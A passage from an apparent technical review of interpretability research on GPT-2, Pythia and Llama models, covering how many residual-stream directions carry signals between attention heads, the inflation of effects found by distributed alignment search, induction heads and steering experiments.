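*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the original paper, comes closest to answering the reply. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the paper and the reply. The conference version keeps the word "illusion" and the same IOI results, and adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset, which partly addresses the objection about facts. It recommends patching at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, and checking how a direction produces its effect as well as whether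 the model's answer changes.

Part of the disagreement is about whether a pathway counts as the model's own structure if the model could use it but doesn't on these prompts. Such a pathway shouldn't count when measuring how much of a component's normal effect one direction carries. Replacing all the layer 8 MLP's neurons changes the logit difference by 8% the opposite way, so the learned direction's 46.7% can't be a share of that effect.

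### Directions taken from the weights

Merullo and colleagues used the same kind of swap to test the inhibition directions they had found in the weights. The swap gave an FLDD of 97.5% and an interchange accuracy of 35%. They compare this with two results from Makelov and colleagues, which were −8% and 0.0% for a "baseline" and 111.5% and 45.1% for a directly optimised vector.

Neither comparison is between equivalent interventions. The −8% comes from swapping all the neurons of the layer 8 MLP, so a higher figure shows only that the inhibition heads matter more than an MLP with little role in the task. The 111.5% is for the gradient direction, which Makelov and colleagues computed from the movers' attention scores by averaging over 2,000 prompts, without training it on the model's answer. The direction they trained on the answer reached 140.7% and 74.8%.

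A better reference is the effect of swapping everything the inhibition heads write. The 2022 swap of all four heads gave a decrease of 128%, and the weight-derived directions achieve 76% of that. They achieve 79% of the 123.6% for the whole stream after layer 8. These ratios are rough because the experiments used different prompts and the 128% is a ratio of averages rather than an average of ratios. Still, they suggest that a single direction per head carries about three quarters of the position signal.

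This is better evidence for low-dimensional signalling than the removal experiments gave, but it covers only the position signal. The directions also have an advantage over learned ones because Merullo and colleagues chose them by composition score, which doesn't favour directions with a large effect on the answer.

### How training inflates an effect

The learned direction in the stream has a larger effect than the whole stream, 140.7% against 123.6%. It would be odd to conclude that one direction carries more of the signal than the activation that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this happens. Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the difference between the two activations, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output, which gives the direction that changes the output fastest. If the rest of the model is approximately linear, then

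$$\text{effect of swapping along } d \approx (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta), \qquad \text{effect of the whole swap} \approx w^\top \Delta$$

The separate effects of any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the total effect. One direction's effect can therefore exceed the total only if the combined effect of the others opposes it.

Suppose $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. The whole swap has an effect of 1. Swapping along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and swapping along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. The extra 0.207 arises because the halfway swap also moves the activation along the second coordinate, in which the prompts don't differ. With $w = (0, 1)$, the whole swap has no effect, but swapping along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, which is the form of the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described.

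The halfway direction gives the largest possible effect. If $\theta$ is the angle between $\Delta$ and $w$, and is below 90 degrees, then

$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole swap}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

In the three-coordinate network, $\theta$ is about 72 degrees and the ratio is 2.08. The best direction would raise the output from 1 to 9.3, although the source input gives only 5. The diagonal, which is illusory, gives exactly 5, so an illusory direction need not have an unusually large effect.

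The usual DAS loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the source answer becomes more probable, so minimising it moves the search towards the halfway direction, past the point where the patched model matches the source prompt. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first patched the last layer's output at the final token, where swapping the whole output has exactly the same effect as changing the entire prompt. Some single direction could exceed that effect in 1,124 task-model pairs, and DAS exceeded it in 1,096 of them. Each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of the whole swap.

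They then retrained from the same starting directions with a loss whose target was the source prompt's effect. The new directions typically produced an effect within about 3% of that target, so most of the excess came from the choice of loss. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was about 80 degrees, and at that angle the formula allows a ratio of 3.3.

Inflation is also common in earlier layers. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole swaps at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models, and DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, DAS changed the answer even though the whole swap had no significant positive effect, either alone or combined with a swap of another region. The median size of those effects was only 4% of the effect of changing the entire prompt.

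The strongest support for the geometric explanation comes from untrained directions. Outside IOI, swapping along the difference between the two classes' average activations had 0.88 times the summed effect of the whole swaps, and swapping along the average gradient had 0.93 times. Swapping along the direction halfway between these two had 2.11 times the summed effect of the whole swaps.

Inflation can affect how researchers rank methods. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as a whole swap. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute this lead to the excess, so the lead is not evidence that DAS locates the relevant information more accurately.

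In a version of IOI with twenty names, by contrast, even the best single direction had a smaller effect than the whole swap in every model, as expected if identifying a name takes several dimensions. With 16 or more directions, DAS again produced a larger effect than the whole swap in every case. Using more directions therefore doesn't prevent inflated effects, and the number of learned directions needed to match the whole swap's effect is not a reliable count of the signal's dimensions.

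### Checks for a tester

The first check is to swap the whole state at the same site, on the same prompt pairs, and report the direction's effect as a share of the full swap's effect. For head 8.6, the whole state is the head's output at the final token, and a good measure of the effect is the change in the gap between head 9.9's scores for the two names. If the tester changes only head 9.9's query input and holds the layer-normalisation divisor fixed, the effects of head 8.6's 64 components add up exactly to the effect of the full swap. Negative effects from other components would then offset any component with more than 100% of the effect.

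If the whole swap has no effect, the direction's effect isn't evidence that the model uses that site. But a component may matter only in combination with others, so before concluding this, the tester should repeat the whole swap while also swapping another region or head. Tanyel and Ayvaz do this and use the larger of the two whole-swap effects as their reference.

The tester should also learn the direction on one set of names and templates and test it on another, which guards against overfitting but doesn't remove inflation. With two names, the DAS swap had a larger effect than the whole swap in all 13 IOI cases that Tanyel and Ayvaz tested on new templates. Retraining with a loss that targets the whole swap's effect is a better test for inflation. The difference between the average activations for the two name orders is also a useful comparison because it needs no training on the answer.

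The tester can check for an unused pathway by repeating the swap along only the readable part of the direction, rescaled to unit length. For head 9.9's query, this part lies in the 64 dimensions that the head's query matrix reads. If the effect drops sharply, the original direction may have relied on an unused pathway. However, an illusory direction can still pass this test, as the three-coordinate network shows.

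It is therefore worth checking whether the patch moves the activation further along the readable part than ordinary prompts do. In the three-coordinate network, ordinary prompts always leave the second coordinate at 0, but the patch sets it to 2. Measuring the patch's total size would not reveal this, because a patch along one direction is never longer than a swap of the whole activation.

Finally, the tester can hold all later attention patterns at their values on the base prompt. In the six small models, this removed 58% of the total excess of DAS over the whole swaps, while the whole swaps kept 90% of their effect. A learned direction can make later heads attend more to the patched token even when the whole swap doesn't. For the inhibition heads, losing the effect would not indicate a problem, because they normally work by changing where the movers attend. Holding every pattern except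 head 9.9's would show how much of the effect on the answer passes through that head's attention.

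## Induction heads and larger models

The inhibition heads mainly signal a choice between two positions, which one direction can represent. An induction head has to match the current token, which could be any of roughly 50,000 in GPT-2's vocabulary, to an earlier occurrence. Induction is therefore a good test of whether low-dimensional signalling extends beyond simple two-way choices.

### How induction works

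In the text "A B ... A", the previous-token head 4.11 adds information about the first A to the residual stream at B. This lets the induction head 5.5 attend to B from the second A. Head 5.5's OV matrix then copies B to the output, which makes the model more likely to predict B next.

Let $x$ be the stream vector at the first A and $y$ the one at the second. If head 4.11 puts all its attention on the first A, its output at B adds this amount to head 5.5's score (leaving out layer normalisation and the factor $\sqrt{64}$):

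$$y^\top W_{QK}^{5.5}\, W_{OV}^{4.11}\, x = y^\top M x$$

For induction to work, this number has to be larger when $x$ and $y$ come from the same token than when they come from different ones.

A matrix $M$ of rank one can't do this for many tokens. It reduces the score to a product of two numbers, one for the current token and one for the earlier token. For every current token whose number is positive, the same earlier token would get the highest score, the one with the largest number. At best, the head could sort tokens into two groups by sign.

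Two dimensions are enough in principle for a head to distinguish tokens, but the right token scores very little above the closest wrong ones. Suppose a head represents 50 tokens as unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle. Each token's dot product is 1 with itself and 0.992 with its neighbours. The head would have to multiply the dot products by more than 600 to score the right token 5 points above its neighbours. With 50 random directions in 64 dimensions, the closest wrong token typically has a dot product of about 0.28, so multiplying by 7 is enough.

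In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) observed this kind of matching develop in a model with two attention layers, one head per layer and no MLPs. They trained it on random sequences from a vocabulary of 64 tokens, each containing a repeated stretch of 10 to 19 tokens, and tested it on sequences with longer repeats and a different mix of tokens. The model's errors on the test sequences dropped abruptly during training, while a one-layer model never learned to copy.

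At the same point in training, the diagonal entries of the product of the second layer's QK matrix and the first layer's OV matrix abruptly began to stand out from the rest. Song and colleagues interpret the product as a multiple of the identity matrix plus noise. Comparing two vectors through the identity matrix gives their dot product, which tends to be highest when the vectors match, so the same matrix works for every token. All its singular values are equal, so no component dominates. A pair of heads in GPT-2 small could approximate the identity only within a 64-dimensional subspace, where the same reasoning applies.

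Song and colleagues also compared the ten strongest directions that the first layer writes with the ten strongest that the second layer reads. The match between the subspaces spanned by these two sets improved abruptly too. However, their main measure is the cosine between the best-matched pair of directions, which reaches 1 if the subspaces share even one direction. This measure can show that the layers connect, but not how many dimensions the connection uses. Based on experiments on larger models, they propose that many heads communicate through a common subspace, which they call a bridge. If so, a single direction can matter to many connections.

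### Strong coupling without a dominant component

Head 4.11 ranks first on Wang's map as a key-composition source for all five of GPT-2 small's main induction heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10), even though no component of its connection to head 5.5 stands out. Wang identified these five heads by their attention on repeated random tokens, but ranked their sources from the weights alone.

The two results are compatible because Merullo and colleagues compared a component with the others in its own head, while Wang compared whole heads with each other. A whole head can score highly because every component scores moderately well. In this invented example, two upstream heads each have 64 equal singular values:

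| Upstream head | Best component's score | Score of each other component | Whole-matrix score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow connection | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.058 |
| Broad connection | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 |

The chance level is 0.036. The broad connection scores higher overall than the narrow one on a map of whole heads, even though the narrow one has an obvious outlier and the broad one has none. A multiple of the identity within a shared subspace would look like the broad connection.

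No component's composition score is an outlier, which is consistent with a many-dimensional signal but doesn't prove one, because the scores don't account for how active each component is on real text. Keeping one component of head 4.11 at a time and recording head 5.5's attention would test this directly. Merullo and colleagues focused their interventions on the query and value connections instead.

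Head 4.11 may also have a broad output, along with the narrow input that Franco and Crovella found. The head needs information about position to find the previous token, but its output has to identify that token. In Song and colleagues' small model, one layer similarly specialised in position and the other in token identity.

### Removing the heads

Wang tested whether his map groups together the heads that perform induction. He linked two heads if at least one of the three kinds of connection between them was unusually strong, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the linked heads into communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads in each of ten runs, along with movers 9.6 and 9.9.

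To measure copying, he gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token, measured in nats. It averaged 12.6 nats in the first block and 0.2 in the repeat, and the difference is the benefit from copying. He then replaced the output of selected heads with its average and measured how much of that benefit disappeared.

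| Heads removed in GPT-2 small | Number | Copying destroyed | Median for matched random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| The other 24 heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| 4.11 and the other 24 | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

Head 4.11 has the strongest connection to every induction head, but removing it alone has almost no effect. Removing the other 24 heads destroys 13.5% of copying, and removing 4.11 as well raises this to 72.9%. Some of those 24 heads evidently provide enough of the same information to make up for the loss of 4.11. The 24 heads don't look important by themselves either, since removing one of five random sets of 24 heads destroyed more copying (36.1%).

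If removing all of head 4.11 reduces performance by only 1.9%, removing one of its components would probably reduce it even less, whether the head's signal uses one dimension or 64. A test of a single direction would therefore need to measure head 5.5's attention directly, or remove the parallel heads too.

Parallel routes seem to matter even more in two larger GPT-2 models. The five strongest induction heads account for only 4.7% of copying in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large, while the communities around them account for 93.4% and 108.5%. (A figure above 100% means the model predicts the repeat worse than the first block.) But the community in GPT-2 large has 184 heads, and removing equally large random sets destroys 20 to 24% of copying. In Pythia-2.8B the community has 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so identifying it does little to narrow down which heads matter.

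MLPs also contribute, but their effect is spread across many neurons. Wang ranked neurons in GPT-2 small by how strongly their outputs align with what the induction heads read. Removing the top 100 reduced copying by less than 1%. Removing the top 1,000 reduced it by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for matched random neurons.

### Deleting two directions from the whole stream

Wang also looked for directions that many heads share. For this he combined the query, key, value and output matrices of every head with the matrices for token embeddings, positions and the model's output. If $X$ stands for each of these matrices in turn, the combined matrix is

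$$S = \sum_X \frac{XX^\top}{\lVert X \rVert_F^2}$$

For a unit direction $v$, the value $v^\top S v$ is the sum, across matrices, of the share of each matrix's squared weight that lies along $v$. Each matrix counts equally because its squared weight along $v$ is divided by its total squared weight. The eigenvectors of $S$ with the largest eigenvalues are therefore the directions that the model's matrices use most heavily overall.

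He kept the two of the top ten directions with the highest ratio of positional to token information, because he reasoned that induction depends on position and that deleting directions full of token content would damage all predictions. GPT-2 stores its position vectors in a matrix, so he could make this choice from the weights alone. The Pythia models have no such matrix, so he ran 32 random-token sequences through them and averaged the middle-layer residual stream vectors at each position.

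He then projected the two directions out of the stream at the input to every layer and before the final output.

| Model | Copying destroyed | Added loss on ordinary text (nats) | Copying destroyed by random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 1.3% |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 | 0.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 | 3.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 0.2% |
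| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 0.2% |

Wang excluded a seventh model, GPT-Neo-125M, because deleting random pairs already destroyed 60 to 98% of its copying.

The percentages alone don't show that the directions are specific to copying. An edit that reduced a model to guessing would make both blocks equally hard to predict, so it would count as destroying 100% of copying. Something close to this seems to have happened in Pythia-2.8B. The edit raised its loss on ordinary text by 9.7 nats, which divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 16,000. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so the edited model predicts ordinary text worse than guessing if the unedited model's loss is above 1.1 nats, which is very likely.

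The evidence is better in GPT-2. In GPT-2 small, the first block's loss rose by only 0.3 nats, while the repeated block's loss rose from 0.25 to 11.89. The model still predicted random tokens about as well as before, but it no longer benefited from the repeat.

Deleting the two directions should also raise the loss somewhat on ordinary text, because ordinary text contains repetition. Removing the 30-head community gives a rough upper estimate of the increase due to lost copying. This removal destroys slightly more copying than the two-direction deletion but adds only 0.51 nats, compared with 1.6 for the deletion. About two thirds of the deletion's increase therefore probably comes from damage to something other than copying.

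Wang's results include pairs that damage ordinary text about as much as the chosen pair does, which give a fairer comparison than random pairs. In GPT-2 large, deleting the two stream coordinates with the largest activations added 1.8 nats to the loss on ordinary text, but raised the loss on repeated tokens only from 0.26 to 0.46. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting the two largest-activation coordinates added 8.4 nats and removed 36.5% of copying, while deleting the chosen pair removed 89.5% with almost the same increase in loss on ordinary text. In both models, copying depends on the chosen pair more than the damage to ordinary text would predict.

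Pythia-2.8B is a counterexample. Deleting the two main directions of its estimated position matrix removed 87.9% of copying and added 6.5 nats. This damaged copying slightly more than deleting the chosen pair did, and added fewer nats. The chosen directions are therefore necessary for copying, and in some models copying depends on them unusually heavily, but they are not specific to induction.

The experiment also does not show that the signal from head 4.11 to head 5.5 has two dimensions. The deletion removes what every component writes along two directions, at every layer. Wang chose these directions for their positional content, so deleting them may stop previous-token heads from finding the previous token. Induction would then fail before any token information reached the induction heads, however many dimensions that information normally uses. Recording head 4.11's attention after the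 deletion would test this explanation in GPT-2. The explanation applies less directly to Pythia, whose heads also get position from rotary embeddings.

Using two directions was also partly a choice. Deleting a third and fourth added little to the damage to copying in Pythia-160m and Pythia-6.9B, but raised it from 85.9% to 100.1% in Pythia-2.8B. This check started at two directions, so it can't show whether one would have been enough.

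### Task information in Llama-3-8B

Some studies of larger models count dimensions in the residual stream without isolating a connection between two heads. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, gave Llama-3-8B prompts with 12 examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a new item to complete. They used 34 relations and also made corrupted prompts whose examples followed no consistent relation.

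They recorded the stream at the query token in layer 30 and looked for directions that varied together with the correct outputs. Between 68 and 73 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions were needed to cover 98% of this shared variation. They then copied the activation along those directions from a clean prompt into its corrupted version.

| Part copied from the clean prompt | Accuracy | Share of lost accuracy restored |
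|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 0% |
| 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Remaining 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole stream vector | 65.5% | 98.1% |

The small subspace is clearly much more effective than the remainder, which has a retained share of zero. But the remainder still matters, because adding it to the subspace restores another 19 percentage points, a removal share of about a fifth.

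Tang and colleagues also swapped the subspace between prompts that asked for different relations. The model switched to the other relation's answer in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% for one from an unrelated task. The effect therefore depends on which directions are swapped.

It is less clear whether these directions carry the task or the answer. Layer 30 is near the end of a 32-layer model, and the clean prompt asks about the same item as the corrupted one, so the clean prompt's stream vector may already contain the correct answer. Copying that vector would then restore accuracy even if it contained nothing about the relation. The swaps have the same problem if both prompts concern the same item. Copying the subspace from a prompt with the same relation but a different item would distinguish the two explanations.

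Seventy dimensions is small compared with the whole residual stream, but it is more than half of the 128 dimensions that a single head in this model can write to. The subspace combines the output of many heads and MLPs, and Tang and colleagues state that their result doesn't imply a low-dimensional circuit.

### Belief tracking in Llama-3-70B

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied a signal closer to communication between heads. In its stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct is asked what one of them believes a container holds. The model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind, using what the paper calls ordering IDs.

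The model copies the character and object IDs to the position of the matching drink. It then copies the IDs of the character and object in the question to the final token. Attention matches the two sets of copies and retrieves the drink's ID, and another attention step uses this ID to retrieve the drink word. Prakash and colleagues call this matching a lookback. Induction, by contrast, needs a copy only at the earlier position, because the current token provides the other side of the match.

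To find the subspaces, they computed singular vectors from 500 stored activations and trained a mask to select a few of those vectors. Between layers 34 and 52, swapping the subspace selected for the drink's ID made the model give the other drink from the same story, as expected. Swapping the whole vector had the same effect, so the result doesn't depend on a pathway that only the subspace swap activates. They describe the subspaces as low-rank but don't give the number of dimensions.

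An ID with two possible values could fit on one line, as the position signal in IOI does, so these stories also favour finding a single direction. Prakash and colleagues repeated the whole-vector swaps in Qwen2.5-14B with three characters, objects and drinks, and found the same mechanism. They did not run subspace swaps in that experiment, so it doesn't show whether the extra alternatives require more dimensions.

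The directions also depend on the text. In BigToM, an existing set of stories about beliefs, the 70-billion-parameter model appears to use the same steps in similar layers. But the subspace that holds the drink's ID in the first set of stories differs considerably from the subspace with the same role in BigToM.

### Several channels in one head

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* uses a language model to describe the text that activates the three strongest query, key and value directions in individual heads of Llama 3.2-1B. In one layer 11 head, a query direction responds to words about festivals and the matching key direction responds to months, holidays and seasonal events. Setting that pair's singular value to zero weakened the head's attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween". Another pair in the same head responds to places.

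This head also uses different directions for unrelated jobs. However, the study uses a fixed three directions per head and doesn't measure how many each job needs. The descriptions are also weaker evidence than the deletion. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* notes that automated methods can produce plausible descriptions even for random directions.

### Comparing the counts

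The numbers below include results from earlier experiments, because the counts for larger models are easy to misread without them.

| Study | Model | What it measured | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Upstream components that stand out in the weights for one connection | 1 for queries, 2 for values, no outlier for keys |
| Wang | Six models, up to 6.9B | Stream directions deleted to stop copying | 2, fixed in advance |
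| Franco and colleagues, ACC++ | Gemma-2 2B | Directions removed to stop a head attending to a token | Mostly 1 per connection |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B | Query and key directions for one property in the box task | 2–3 for order, 9–10 for identity |
| Tang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Stream directions that vary with the correct outputs over 34 relations | 68–73 |
| Prakash and colleagues | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Stream directions that carry ordering IDs | Low-rank, no number given |

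The higher counts come from tasks with more alternatives to distinguish, and the methods differ, so the table doesn't show that larger models use more dimensions. ACC++ offers the best comparison across sizes because it counts directions the same way in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2 2B. Its lower bound is mostly one in both models.

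## What may be claimed about the meaning of a direction

A direction can carry much of a signal without anyone knowing what the signal represents. Merullo and colleagues assign a meaning to the inhibition directions. They think component 8.10.1 carries a position, and that its output makes head 9.9 attend less to either the first name or the second, whatever the names are. Their main evidence comes from steering, which means setting a direction to chosen values and recording how the downstream head responds.

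### Steering head 9.9

Component 8.10.1 has rank one, so its output is always $\alpha u$, where $u$ is a fixed unit vector and the number $\alpha$ normally depends on the prompt. Merullo and colleagues replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with $\alpha u$ and chose $\alpha$ themselves. They used 200 IOI prompts, half with the correct name first and half with the repeated name first.

Lowering $\alpha$ raised the inhibition score when the repeated name came first, and lowered it when the correct name came first. Raising $\alpha$ did the opposite. Negative values therefore make head 9.9 avoid the first name and positive values make it avoid the second, even when that leads to the wrong answer. Which sign goes with which name is arbitrary, because reversing both vectors of a singular component leaves the matrix unchanged. Steering with random heads, or with components that have other functions,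 did not switch which name the head avoided.

The algebra of the attention score shows what this result requires. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the stream vectors at the first and second names. Leaving out layer normalisation and the factor $\sqrt{64}$, adding $\alpha u$ at the final token changes the gap between their scores by

$$\alpha\, u^\top W_{QK}\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

Both $u$ and $W_{QK}$ come from the weights. For a given $\alpha$ to favour the same position on most prompts, the vectors at the two names must differ consistently along the direction $W_{QK}^\top u$. Half of the position signal is therefore present at the names before any inhibition head writes to the final token.

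Merullo and colleagues conclude that the signal is independent of content. Once head 8.10's output is replaced, the head's attention and values no longer have any effect, so the output contains nothing from the prompt. The replaced output still controls which name head 9.9 avoids. They compare the signal to a pointer into an indexed list.

This is good evidence that head 9.9 can respond to position alone. It is much weaker evidence that head 8.10 normally sends only a position, because replacing its output also removes anything else it would have sent. When Wang and colleagues reversed only the name signal from the four inhibition heads, the model still favoured the correct name, but the logit difference halved to 1.77. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore includes both signals in its causal model of the task.

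A chosen value of $\alpha$ can also be larger than any the head writes itself, and might then act through pathways the model doesn't normally use, like those Makelov and colleagues demonstrated. Steering only within the range of $\alpha$ found on ordinary prompts would reduce this risk. The component's normal outputs fall on opposite sides of zero in the two name orders, so steering at least imitates a difference that occurs naturally.

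That difference alone would not show which way the direction pushes the downstream head. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that a direction that detects a concept can suppress that concept when added to the activations. The inhibition directions seem to have the expected effect, since swapping in their values from the other name order moves the answer towards the other name.

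### The duplicate-token plane

Merullo and colleagues also steered in the plane spanned by the duplicate-token directions of components 3.0.1 and 3.0.2. They added vectors from this plane to the stream at one of the two names in the first clause, just before the inhibition heads. Adding or removing the duplicate signal at a name changed which name head 9.9 avoided.

The steering moved only along a diagonal of the plane, which is a single direction. The result would look the same if the duplicate signal were one-dimensional and lay between two singular vectors. Steering along several lines in the plane would show whether the second dimension does anything the first doesn't.

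The experiment also placed the vector at a name in the first clause, whereas head 3.0 normally writes its duplicate signal at the second "John". The result shows that later heads respond to the signal in the first clause, but not that they rely on it there in ordinary text.

### First and second, or before and after "and"

"Position" could mean several things. Wang and colleagues ruled out absolute position by patching in the inhibition heads' outputs from prompts with longer openings. The logit difference barely changed (3.57 compared with 3.56). They expected the signal to depend mostly on the distance between the two mentions of the repeated name.

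In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention layers, then deleted the features of layer 5 one at a time on IOI prompts. The three features that clearly mattered all respond to a repeated token whose earlier mention came just before or after "and".

They tested this interpretation without the autoencoders by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second mention of the repeated name with outputs from altered prompts. They measured the share of the logit difference that remained, compared with setting those outputs to zero.

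| Change to the prompt that supplied the replacement | Logit difference preserved |
|---|---|
| New names, filler at the start and filler between the two mentions | 93% |
| "and" changed to "alongside" | 43% |

The first change alters the names, their absolute positions and the distance between the mentions, but keeps the repeated name on the same side of "and". Changing one word does far more damage. This fits the role of the induction heads, because they attend to "and" when the repeated name comes first.

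The remaining 43% suggests that "and" is only part of the signal, or that the model partly treats "alongside" as a substitute. The experiment also concerns layers 5 and 6, which supply the inhibition heads, not component 8.10.1 itself. But it shows why steering on IOI prompts can't determine what the direction means. All 15 standard templates join the names with "and", so "the first name" and "the name before 'and'" always refer to the same token.

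### Recalling the missing item

To test whether the inhibition directions can index more than two items, Merullo and colleagues created a list-recall task. Each prompt lists several objects to buy, then repeats all but one of them in a different order, and the model must supply the missing one. For example, after "pencil, cup, pear" and then "pear, pencil", the answer is "cup". Shuffling the second list prevents the model from continuing a repeated pattern. They made 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

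The inhibition heads attend to the repeated objects on this task, as they do to the repeated name in IOI. Steering one component could make head 9.9 attend mostly to the first or last item, but not to every item in between.

Suppose item $j$ gets a score of $a_j$ from everything except the direction, and each unit of $\alpha$ adds $b_j$, so its total score is $a_j + \alpha b_j$. If all the $a_j$ are equal, the item with the largest $b_j$ scores highest for every positive $\alpha$, and the item with the smallest $b_j$ does for every negative $\alpha$. In this case, simple geometry predicts that a direction will select only the ends of the list if $b_j$ rises steadily from the first item to the last.

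A second direction removes this restriction in principle. If item $j$ has the values $(j, -j^2)$ along two directions, and the researcher sets the steering values to $(2m, 1)$, its score is

$$2mj - j^2 = m^2 - (j - m)^2$$

This score is highest for item $m$, 1 above its neighbours however long the list is. But the values keep growing with $j$. If the item vectors have a limited length, they get closer together as the list grows, and the gaps between scores shrink.

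Merullo and colleagues steered three components together. They list them as 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.6.10, but they also say they left out head 7.3, so the last label is probably a misprint for 8.10.1. They tried every combination of values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, which gives 9,261 settings for each list length, and recorded which item head 9.9 attended to most on average.

The settings formed a neat pattern, with one region for the first item, one for the last, and a wedge for each item added between them. With about nine or ten items, the wedges became small and started to break up.

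The researchers then chose a setting according to the position of the correct item. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% on three-item lists and reached about 51% on eight-item lists, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four items. Guessing among eight items would give 12.5%, so the directions have some control over the answer. But the researchers supplied the position of the correct item, so the gain does not show that the model became better at working out which item was missing.

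### Is there a capacity limit?

Merullo and colleagues think longer lists cause errors because more items have to share the same small space. But crowding can't be the only cause, because with three items the regions are large and tidy, yet the unmodified model is wrong 36% of the time. Setting the components by hand removes more than half of those errors. In those cases, the model had room to indicate the right item but wrote the wrong values.

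The broken regions are also ambiguous. For a single prompt, if each item's score is linear in the three settings, the settings that favour a given item form one connected region with flat sides. The direct connection to head 9.9 is linear in this sense, apart from layer normalisation. The breaks must therefore have another source, such as averaging over 250 prompts, indirect effects through other components, or a grid too coarse to resolve small regions. Plotting the regions for individual prompts would help separate these explanations.

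The better test would be to record the model's own values along the three directions on prompts it gets wrong. If crowding causes the errors, those values should lie close to the boundary between the correct item and a neighbour. If they lie deep inside another item's region, the mistake happened earlier.

Larger models also perform better. Pythia-6.9B stays accurate up to about ten objects, and Merullo and colleagues explicitly do not rule out that scaling could solve the problem. They also leave open whether larger models use the same mechanism with more capacity or a different mechanism.

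In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied a related task in nine newer models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using prompts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" They replaced the final token's stream vector with one from a second prompt, designed so that three possible retrieval methods would give different answers. A model could retrieve the answer by its position in the list, by the word the question mentions, or by a pointer to the answer itself.

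In Gemma-2 2B, with 20 groups of items, position controlled the answer at the two ends of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the position the patch indicated, so the position signal had blurred but not disappeared. The model compensated with the other two methods, which pick out a single group more sharply.

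Gur-Arieh and colleagues then fitted a formula to the model's predictions and measured agreement on a scale where 1 means identical probabilities. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than assuming all items were equally likely, while one that combined all three methods scored 0.95.

This supports the idea that position signals become less precise in long lists. It doesn't support a limit of nine or ten items, or a limit that comes from having three dimensions, because the patches replaced the whole stream vector. It also suggests that the position signal can fail without producing a wrong answer. The name signal in IOI may be a small-scale version of the same arrangement.

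### Strong coupling with little effect

Component 8.3.0 couples more strongly to head 9.9's queries than any other component does, but it barely affects inhibition on IOI prompts, so Merullo and colleagues looked for another function.

A test of whether a head's output promotes the token it attends to gave 0% for head 8.3 and 100% for head 9.9, which ruled out copying for head 8.3. In ordinary web text, head 8.3 often attends to words that could plausibly come next. A test of this pattern used 84 pairs of nouns and verbs, in texts such as "I see the pork. I am eating" and the same text with "drinking". Head 8.3 gave about 35% of its attention to nouns that suited the verb and about 5% to those that didn't.

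If component 8.3.0 passes this information to head 9.9, steering the component should make head 9.9 attend to the same word. Merullo and colleagues added −1,000 times the component's output vector to the residual stream, ten times the largest value they used in the list task. Head 9.9's attention to the word rose from 9% to 12% on average, but the effect was inconsistent across examples. Merullo and colleagues suggest that phrases of several tokens may explain some failures. For "the corridor", head 8.3 attends to "corridor", but head 9.9 would have to attend to "the" to start copying the phrase.

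A rise of three percentage points from such a large vector is weak evidence of a specific signal. A random vector of the same length might disturb attention by a similar amount, so it would be a useful control.

The attention formula suggests one way the coupling could be strong but the effect small. A high composition score means that head 9.9's attention scores depend heavily on the attended tokens' components along $W_{QK}^\top u$. But if all the tokens in a prompt have similar components along this direction, steering raises their scores about equally and has little effect on attention. Measuring how much these components differ between tokens would test this explanation without steering.

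### Describing signals in words

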